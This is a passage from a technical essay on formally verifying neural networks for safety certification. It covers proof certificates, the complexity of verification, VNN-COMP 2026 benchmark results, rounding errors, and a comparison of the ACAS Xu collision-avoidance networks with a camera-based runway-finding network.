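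In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou. On collision-avoidance networks, this slowed verification by 5.7% on average, and checking a certificate was usually much faster than finding the proof. But a certificate needs an entry for every case, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) made certificates 37% to 82% smaller by removing intermediate results that the final proof didn't use.

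The checker has to be trustworthy too. Marabou's original checker used rounded arithmetic, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language in which developers can prove the checker correct. George and colleagues use the proof assistant Lean similarly. They had 13 proofs from α-CROWN for 30 properties, but they do not trust these until Lean has checked the supporting records. They report only 6 Lean-checked proofs for the same properties.

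Even a correct certificate usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers, while real computers round. In the common single-precision format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still be wrong about the one running on a particular computer.

Murray measured how much rounding matters for a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic. In ordinarily trained image networks, rounding broke some guarantees, but only for distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people normally use, a search found no false guarantee for any test image. Murray also altered the weights of a digit-reading network to magnify rounding errors. Its accuracy barely changed, but 24 of its 9,549 guarantees were false. Murray's solution is to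 calculate how far rounding could move the outputs, and to certify an image only if the network's highest-scoring answer leads by enough to cover both the rounding and the allowed change to the image.

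## How large a network and how rich a property can be proved

Verifiers have proved properties of a network with 138 million weights, although Premise 4 also includes the claim that proofs about networks are infeasible, even for properties that engineers can state exactly. Checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them. Some large networks can still be checked because NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and because the proofs about large image networks cover only small regions of input.

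### Encoding a logic problem in a network

The proof of NP-completeness starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables with "or", and any of the three may be negated. The task is to find values that make every clause true, or to show that there are none. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

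*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) shows how to turn any such formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Since an input could also be a fraction, the network needs a way to penalise fractions. For each variable *x* it has two neurons that together give

ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½).

This is the distance from *x* to ½, and it reaches its largest value, ½, only when *x* is exactly 0 or 1. For each clause, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", the network has one more neuron:

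ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))).

If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, this neuron gives 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's output is the sum of the variable terms minus the sum of the clause terms. This output is at most *n*/2, and it equals *n*/2 only when every input is 0 or 1 and the inputs satisfy the whole formula.

For the formula with the two clauses "*a* or *b* or *c*" and "not *a* or not *b* or not *c*", *n*/2 is 1.5.

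| *a*, *b*, *c* | Variable terms | Clause terms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a verifier must check the claim that the output is always below 1.5. The first row is both a counterexample to the claim and a solution of the formula. For a formula with no solution, the corresponding claim would be true, and proving it would show that no solution exists. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore decide every 3-SAT formula quickly. The network is also small. An earlier version of the proof, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), counts 2*n* + *m* hidden neurons for *n* variables and *m* clauses.

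### What worst-case hardness implies

NP-completeness describes how the work can grow as problems get larger, so it can't be used to predict how long a verifier will need for one particular runway detector. Training isn't designed to produce networks that encode logic puzzles, and in a small region around one image most ReLUs may be fixed as either active or inactive, leaving fewer cases to check.

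Verifiers can handle even some networks built from logic puzzles. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of them with solutions and half without. The largest formulas have 100 variables, which allow about 10³⁰ combinations of values. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 four verifiers solved all 100 networks, with a limit of about 100 seconds for each. But an applicant for certification cannot know beforehand that a verifier will finish, and a slightly larger network or region may take far longer.

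Researchers have looked for restrictions on networks that would make verification easy in every case. One candidate is a limit on width, the number of neurons in each layer. The encoding above needs more neurons in its one layer for every extra variable, so it doesn't show whether deep but narrow networks are easier to verify. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is still NP-complete for networks with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1.

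The construction packs all the variables into that one input, as digits in base 4. The digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or about 0.453. Successive layers read off one digit at a time. A ReLU network's output cannot jump, so the encoding leaves gaps between the permitted digits in which the output can change gradually. Another part of the network detects inputs that are not close to any valid code. At width 1, verification is easy because the output never switches between rising and falling as the input increases. For widths 2 and 3, with any input between 0 and 1 allowed, the difficulty of verification is an open question.

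Many safety properties concern a network that runs repeatedly, such as a controller that chooses a new braking force many times a second. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) showed that a network of width 4, applied again and again to its own output, can simulate any computer program. With no time limit, checking whether such a network ever reaches a forbidden state is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. With a limit of *T* steps, the problem is NP-complete if we measure the work against *T*, but much harder if we measure it against the number of digits needed to write *T*. Certification can usually avoid the undecidable case, since a landing or an emergency stop takes a limited time. But making a controller narrower doesn't guarantee an easy proof, and longer time spans can take much more computation to check.

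Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network has a finite number of possible inputs. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, found that this makes verifying the usual linear properties neither easier nor harder, since the problem remains NP-complete. Earlier work had suggested that rounding made it much harder. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to properties that refer to individual bits of a number, combined with a precision specified separately from the network.

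### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP gives every verifier the same networks, properties and time limits, on rented computers of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, with α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second. Thirteen tools competed in 2026, and α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple verifier, which only searches for counterexamples and then computes quick bounds without splitting into cases, settled 1,551 tasks, but only 544 of these were proofs.

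The results were best when the inputs were measured quantities. The table shows how many tasks the winner settled, either by proof or by counterexample.

| Network's job | Inputs | Weights | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | Rules for the advice given over ranges of positions and speeds | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold throughout a bounded set of states | 12 of 12 |
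| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 60,000 to 262,000 | Stability, correct direction of change, and if-then rules | 62 of 62 |
| Database lookup and video streaming | 1 to 308 | 33,000 to 37 million | Limits on error, and larger outputs for larger inputs | 194 of 194 |
| Power-grid control | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | Physical limits hold near a known load | 68 of 69 |

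These properties are much richer than local robustness. The safety certificates, for example, must hold in every permitted state of the system, including states far from any training example. The original ACAS Xu study in 2017 took seconds to days per property and left some unfinished, but three verifiers now settle each of the 186 tasks within about two minutes. Some of the database networks are also large, so a large number of weights does not by itself prevent a broad proof, though having few inputs to split helps a great deal.

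### How small the proved regions are for images

The competition's largest network is VGG-16, a convolutional network with 138 million weights that classifies photographs. The next table gives the winner's results on the main image recognition benchmarks. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, vision transformers use attention, and YOLO is a widely used family of object detectors.

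| Task | Network | Change allowed to the image | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | VGG-16, 138 million weights | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | ResNet, 3.6 million weights | Small change to the pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Tiny photographs, 100 classes | Two ResNets, up to 3.8 million weights | Small change to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
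| Tiny photographs, 10 classes | Two vision transformers, up to 76,000 weights | 1/255 of the brightness range | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Object detection | YOLOv2 with a much smaller core | Small change to the pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects | Up to 7.4 million weights | Camera moves about 0.01 mm or turns 0.00025° | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | Up to 1.8 million weights | 1 to 15 brightness steps | 0 | 36 | 9 |

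VGG-16 is a full-sized network, so proofs about large image networks are possible. But most of the other networks are simplified. The YOLO detector takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The transformers have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The traffic-sign networks restrict most or all of their weights to plus or minus 1, which lets them run on small computers.

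The regions are far smaller than the changes that occur when a camera is in use. For the indoor objects, a proof covers a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 metres per second travels in half a millionth of a second. The description of the VGG-16 tasks gives the number of pixels that may change but not the size of the change, so the score of 18 out of 18 is hard to compare with the other rows.

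The traffic signs are the closest to a real driving task, and no verifier proved any of the 45 properties. The main reason was that most of the properties were false, not that the verifiers lacked computing power. For 36 of them, α,β-CROWN found an altered picture that the network misread. A Collins Aerospace network in the competition's secondary track has 1.2 million inputs, about the size of a real camera image. All six of its properties were also false, so the competition has no example of a proof for an image of that size.

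The organisers of the ResNet and transformer tasks removed images that quick bounds could already settle, so the table does not give success rates for typical images. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, since the winner left 77 tasks unsettled for transformers about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. The result depends on the size of the region, the type of arithmetic and how the network was trained.

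Memory is another limit, because the graphics processor has to hold both the network and the records of the proof. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that bounding one very wide layer took about 27 gigabytes on a single processor, or half that on each of two. Splitting the work this way loosened the bounds for deeper networks. Dividing only the stored weights between processors left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for each neuron took up most of the memory, and this method does not divide them, so adding processors helps less than the size of the weights would suggest.

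### The accuracy cost of provable networks

Certified training makes proofs easier but reduces accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, measured both effects on six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Standard accuracy in the table is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change to the image can alter the answer. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains larger images in 200 classes.

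| Pictures and allowed change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

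Networks trained in the ordinary way classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Training for provable robustness to a change of 2/255, less than 1% of the brightness range, reduces this to about 84%. Training for robustness to 8/255, a change people still barely notice, produces a network that misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered pictures. A safety assessor would have little use for a proof that such a network's answers are stable.

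In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. The wide network at 2/255 has the highest standard accuracy in the table and by far the most timeouts. Its certified accuracy is lower than the normal network's, perhaps because the verifier ran out of time and not because the network is less robust.

### Wrong verdicts

A safety case that relies on a proof also relies on the verifier being correct. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong result and awards 10 for a correct one. The table breaks down the errors of the eight tools that gave wrong results or failed to provide a valid counterexample.

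| Verifier | Errors in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The count combines false proofs, which could put a dangerous network into service, with invalid counterexamples, which merely waste an engineer's time. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. SobolBox reports a property as proved when a search of sample points finds no violation, so it is unsound by design.

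False proofs may also go undetected, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and mark a reported proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may use a better method for these networks, but its perfect score needs independent checking before anyone relies on it. The people who set the tasks had already removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining ones may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also solved only about a quarter of the tasks for the 100-class ResNets.

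Proof certificates would deal with most of this. The organisers want to require them eventually, but did not in 2026.

### Exact numbers and real computers

Verifiers that model networks with exact arithmetic can miss the effects of rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. SoftSign, defined as *x*/(|*x*| + 1), is a common substitute for sigmoid (S-shaped) functions, which take more computation. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In common 32-bit arithmetic, however, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. A proof from the formula that SoftSign never decreases would therefore not hold for the program that computes it.

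Rounding also depends on the order the software adds numbers in, so two computers may give different outputs for the same network and image. The standard file format for exchanging networks doesn't record enough detail to determine which output is correct.

The rules of earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to reject another tool's proof. They also fixed one reference program to calculate the outputs, which makes the verdicts repeatable, but a car or aircraft may use a different program.

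One way to close the gap is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs. They assembled 912 test programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 weights. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. The verifiers couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them the code for the mathematical functions made little difference.

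Exact verification of the running program therefore lags far behind verification of idealised networks. A safety margin like the one in Murray's method is more practical. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, can also allow for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors. Such margins work well for a property like "the obstacle is no more than 10 metres closer than reported", but less well for a property that has no slack, such as the claim that SoftSign never decreases.

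### AI-written verifiers and better provers

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University used the AI coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up. It settled 3,108 tasks in the main track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh. Vibecheck mostly combines already published techniques, though its developers think its method for splitting cases on graphics processors may be new.

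This removes one obstacle, the years of specialist work that a competitive verifier used to need. A company could now have an AI system write a verifier for its own type of network. An assessor would not have to trust that code if the verifier produced certificates and a checker that had been separately proved correct accepted them. AI systems might also find better ways to split cases, or write verifiers that handle rounding correctly.

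More capable provers still face a limit from complexity theory. A counterexample is always short, but a proof that none exists may have to be very long. Most computer scientists believe that some true statements of this kind have no short proof in any proof system. If so, even the most capable prover could not find one. This limit again concerns the worst case, and short proofs may well exist for the networks that engineers want to certify.

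Kaulen's six networks give a rough idea of what a perfect prover would achieve. If it settled every task that timed out, and all of those properties were true, certified accuracy for the normal CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 would rise from 66.04% to 72.62%, still about 11 percentage points below its standard accuracy. The wide network would rise from 60.28% to 74.61%. At 8/255 the normal network would improve only from 35.49% to 36.83%. The remaining gap consists of images that the network classifies correctly but for which a counterexample exists. Reducing it requires a more robust network, and a prover can help only by showing engineers where the current one fails.

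A perfect prover would not make the regions more realistic either. The indoor-object benchmark describes a moving camera by the range of brightness each pixel takes during the movement, and allows every combination of values in those ranges. This adds few unrealistic pictures when the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre. If it moves several centimetres, however, each pixel near the edge of an object could be anywhere from dark to bright, and the region would include pictures in which the object is unrecognisable noise. The network would misclassify some of those pictures, so the property would be false however good the prover was. To prove something useful about the larger movement, engineers would first have to describe exactly which pictures a moving camera can produce.

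## Two aircraft functions compared: collision avoidance and camera-guided landing

In tests, verifiers do best on networks with a few measured inputs and worst on networks that take images as input. But the networks also differ in size, training and purpose, so one can't tell from the scores alone which difference matters. Two aviation projects allow a closer comparison. One uses networks to advise an aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, and the other uses a network to find a runway in camera images. Nobody can read either kind of network the way an engineer reads a design, a wrong answer from either could contribute to an accident, and engineers have tried to build a certification case for both.

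### The table behind ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it uses seven quantities to choose one of five advisories about a nearby aircraft, known as the intruder. The advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading at 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn at 3 degrees per second.

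| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading |
| *v*ₒ and *v*ᵢ | Speeds of the aircraft and the intruder |
| τ | Time until the two aircraft lose their separation in height |
| Previous advisory | The last of the five advisories issued |

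The designers modelled encounters as a series of uncertain steps and, instead of writing the advice by hand, had a computer work out the expected cost of each advisory in each situation. These costs are stored in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five such tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers nearly 90 million situations, which combine 10 values of τ, 41 distances, 39 values of each angle and 12 values of each speed.

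Such a table is a complete specification for a network that replaces it. *X* is the list of situations, and *P* requires the network to give the same advisory as the table. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is sensible, because the table already contains the right one. Engineers can validate whether the table's advice prevents collisions before anyone trains a network.

Each table takes up 944 megabytes, too much for most certified aircraft computers. Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate a table, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each advisory, the lowest being best. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

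### Ten properties checked in 2017

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used their solver to check ten properties of these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its set *X* contains every input with

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet,

−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians,

ψ ≥ 3.10 radians,

*v*ₒ ≥ 980 feet per second,

*v*ᵢ ≥ 960 feet per second.

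The condition *P* is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score, which means the network must never advise the aircraft to carry on as it is. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of computing. It needed about 52,000 case splits in total, whereas the 300 ReLUs of a single network could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ cases.

The other properties had mixed results.

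| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant and much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying the same way more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
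| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large separation in height: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| 8 | Large separation in height after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

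The two false properties had different explanations. For property 2, the requirement was at fault. Katz and colleagues accepted the violations because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, the solver found an input where the network's output differed from the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim that its results were strictly sound.

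Even a true property may provide little assurance. The two aircraft in property 3 approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn would change an aircraft's heading by less than three degrees in that time.

The ten properties also leave most of the advice unchecked. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks matched 92% to 99% of the entries that were "clear of conflict", but only 57% to 70% of those that called for a turn. These figures count a weak left in place of a strong left as an error, though that may do no harm. The table also has ten values of τ while the networks cover only nine, so the networks may have been trained on a different version. Still, a network can satisfy a short list of sensible properties and often depart from its specification in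 the situations that matter most.

Boniol and colleagues report that four of the ten properties fail on the table itself for at least one previous advisory. If so, researchers had been testing networks against requirements that the original system does not meet. However, properties 5 and 7 fail only for previous advisories that they were never meant to cover. The check must also have used a restated form of properties 1 and 2, because they concern scores, which the version of the table used for the check leaves out.

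### Storing the exceptions

With a complete table, engineers can do much more than check ten properties. They can find every mistake the network makes and correct it. This design, called a safety net, takes four steps:

1. Train a network on the whole table.
2. Run the network on every entry and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store each entry that the network gets wrong, with the right answer, in a small table of exceptions.
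4. In flight, round the measured situation to the nearest entry and look for it among the exceptions. If it is there, use the stored answer, and otherwise use the network's.

The combination gives the right answer for every entry, however bad the network is. A worse network only needs a longer list of exceptions. Overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, is not a concern either, because the training examples include every possible input and the network is meant to memorise them.

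Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested the design at the German Aerospace Center. They used HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xu and its counterpart for airliners. HCAS advises left and right turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

The researchers varied the number of layers from 2 to 7, the number of neurons per layer from 25 to 200, and the function each neuron applies. They trained each combination five times. The best networks had 3 to 5 layers with 50 to 100 neurons each, and the ReLU function worked better than two newer functions. Training the networks only to pick the best advisory, rather than to reproduce every score, also helped. For small networks, this cut the typical number of exceptions by a factor of at least ten.

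| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 layers of 100 neurons | 5 layers of 100 neurons |
| Inputs to each | 3 | 4 |
| Table entries for each | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the network gets right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

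The exceptions number about 7,500 entries for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. With them, each system matches its table at every entry. Both systems would fit on a recent flight management computer with 512 megabytes of memory.

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, which gives savings of about 860 times for HCAS and 18 times for VCAS. However, the simplified tables are far smaller than the full one. HCAS, for instance, fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the best advisory for each entry, in a fixed order and at one byte each, would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets. More compact storage of the exceptions could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but the plain list could also shrink to about 17 MiB, because half a byte can encode any one of the nine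 advisories.

Networks might save more memory on full-sized tables, but those tables can also be compressed without a network. Boniol and colleagues rewrote the five ACAS Xu tables as binary decision diagrams, which reach the answer through a series of yes-or-no questions and store repeated parts only once. The diagrams reproduce every advisory exactly and take up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes per table. Like the German networks, they omit the costs, so they cannot handle several intruders at once. Engineers can check a network against a complete table, but they may not need the network if they can compress the table itself.

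### Between the grid points

The table's entries form a grid, and a real intruder is rarely exactly at a grid point. The HCAS grid has steps of 9 degrees in each angle and steps in distance that grow from 25 feet for close intruders to 8,000 feet for distant ones. The system rounds every measurement to the grid before passing it to the network, so the network receives only inputs that have been checked. The guarantee does not cover the effect of this rounding.

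This matters if the original system handles the gaps between entries differently. Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as also rounding to the nearest entry, in which case the safety net changes nothing. But according to Christensen and colleagues, the original versions blend the costs of neighbouring entries. For example, with invented figures, one entry might have costs of 10 for "clear of conflict" and 12 for "weak left", and the next 40 and 20. A quarter of the way from the first entry to the second, blending gives costs of 17.5 and 14, so the advice is "weak left", which has the lower cost. Rounding uses the first entry's costs and gives "clear of conflict".

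*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier safety net that did cover the gaps. The method divides the input space into boxes with table entries at their corners. Verifiers then determine which advisories the network could give anywhere inside each box. A box passes if each of those advisories matches the table entry at one or more of its corners. In flight, the system would use the network in boxes that had passed and the table in the others.

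This proof covers infinitely many situations, but only those in which τ is zero and the two aircraft fly at 438 and 414 feet per second. These limits left three inputs and 304,000 boxes, whereas covering the table's full range of speeds would have taken about 37 million boxes. The requirement is also looser where the advice changes, because any corner's answer is acceptable anywhere in the box. Engineers who want a safety net can therefore have exact agreement at the grid points or looser agreement everywhere between them, but nobody has yet shown the looser agreement for the whole system.

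### Finding a runway with a camera

The landing network comes from Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. It is part of a landing aid for small aircraft approaching paved runways in daylight and good visibility, and the aid's only external sensor is a camera. Daedalean and EASA studied how to certify the aid in Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), a ten-month project that ended in March 2020. EASA later used the aid as a worked example in its guidance on machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a second project, which studied a network that spots other aircraft.

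As EASA describes it, the system finds a runway in the camera image and crops the image around it. A convolutional network then locates the runway's four corners. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate where the aircraft is, smooths the result over successive images, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct path. Because the system only gives the pilot information, EASA rates its worst failure as hazardous. That failure could be more severe if the system were connected to an autopilot.

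This division of labour reduces the effect of opacity. The network outputs four points, and the cockpit display shows them because a person can see at a glance whether they are on the corners of the runway. A reviewer can use the usual methods to check the conventional software that comes after the network.

The requirements on the network concern the distribution of its errors over sequences of images. For example, the average error in a corner's position might have to be below two pixels in 99% of sequences (again, the figures are invented). Engineers also have to work out how such errors affect the guidance. If each pixel covers 0.05 degrees, an error of two pixels can shift an estimated angle by 0.1 degrees, or about 3.5 metres at a distance of two kilometres. The project included a sensitivity analysis to measure such effects.

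A requirement on the distribution of errors is precise enough to test, but it allows some wrong answers without specifying which ones. ACAS Xu's table, by contrast, determines whether each answer is right.

The evidence for the landing network came mainly from data:

- The developers listed the conditions that the images had to cover, including altitude, distance, sideways offset, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast.
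- People marked the four corners in every image, and others checked samples of their work.
- A separate group prepared the test images. The developers split the data by runway and by landing, so that the tests included runways the network had never seen.
- The developers retrained the network on different parts of the data to check that its performance did not depend heavily on a few images.
- Flight tests compared the system's output with satellite positioning and, where available, a radio landing system.

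The system also estimates its own uncertainty and is designed to detect images unlike those it was trained on. It can switch off its guidance if the uncertainty is too high or if it detects such an image.

EASA notes that the project teams did not write out the complete requirements, which would be central to a real assessment. The flight tests used ordinary commercial processors that were not certified for aircraft. The developers studied the network's robustness with saliency maps, which can suggest faults but cannot rule them out. No proof covered all the images the camera might take, even for a single runway. EASA still considered that an applicant could meet its objectives for this use without an extra layer of protection. Cima and colleagues state that their report should not create any expectation of future certification.

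### The same four steps with images

To build a safety net for the landing network, engineers would first have to list its possible inputs. The network reads colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, so the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. For comparison, Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full-sized version of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion entries for each of its parts. At the 20 microseconds HCAS takes per answer, one processor could check every entry for one part in less than seven hours.

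The engineers might list the conditions of flight, such as distance, altitude and sideways offset, instead of the images, and divide these conditions into a grid, as in ACAS Xu. But each point on the grid corresponds to a vast number of images, because the runway may be wet, its paint may be worn, a cloud may shade it, or a lorry may be parked beside it. Testing one image at each point would leave nearly all the others untested.

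The next requirement is a right answer for each input. This is easier to define for the landing network than for a pedestrian detector, because a runway's corners have fixed coordinates that surveyors can measure. Given the camera's position and angle, geometry determines exactly where each corner should appear in the image, so the condition *P* is precise. But the calculation requires the aircraft's position, so it cannot give the right answer from an image alone.

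Storing the exceptions would not help either. The developers could save every test image that the network gets wrong, together with the correct corners, but these answers would almost never be used. The camera would rarely produce exactly the same image in flight, since slight noise alone changes many pixels, and the network would still make similar mistakes on new images.

Rounding to the nearest stored image also fails, because images with similar pixel values can show different scenes. Suppose the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, and a faraway runway covers 200 pixels that each differ from the grass by 100 brightness steps. Erasing the runway changes the image by √(200 × 100²), or about 1,400. Making all 262,144 pixels just 3 steps brighter changes it by √(262,144 × 3²), or about 1,500. The image with no runway is therefore closer to the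 original than the slightly brighter image of the same runway.

### Which obstacle does the blocking

The size of the network is not the main obstacle. The safety net for the collision network would still work if that network had a billion weights, provided that engineers had time to run the network on every entry. Shrinking the landing network to 300 neurons would still leave too many possible images to list.

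Nobody can explain why the collision networks' weights produce a particular turn, but engineers can build a safety net without knowing. They only have to run the network and compare its answers with the table, which they could do even if the weights were secret. Premise 3 of the argument against sign-off is true of both networks, but engineers can still check either one when all inputs and answers are available.

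The collision network can be checked because it has few inputs and its right answers are written down. An exhaustive check requires both. If a network rated the risk of a flight from only five numbers, experts might still disagree about the right rating. A network that sorts a thousand numbers has an exact rule for every answer but too many possible inputs to try. A verifier might still prove that the sorting network is correct, because the rule applies directly to the numbers it receives. For the landing network, the rule applies to the aircraft's position, and no exact description connects that position to all the images the camera could produce.

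The same difficulty arises in collision avoidance if a neural network has to find the intruder from camera images, as in the second project. The safety net would then give the table's advice for whatever distance and direction the network reported, even if they were wrong.

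## Whether testing can replace proof

The evidence for the landing network, and for most networks that read camera images, has to come mainly from tests. Premise 5 of the argument against sign-off is that testing cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that critical functions require. How far this is true depends on how many tests a given claim needs.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a network fails each trial with an unknown probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

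(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

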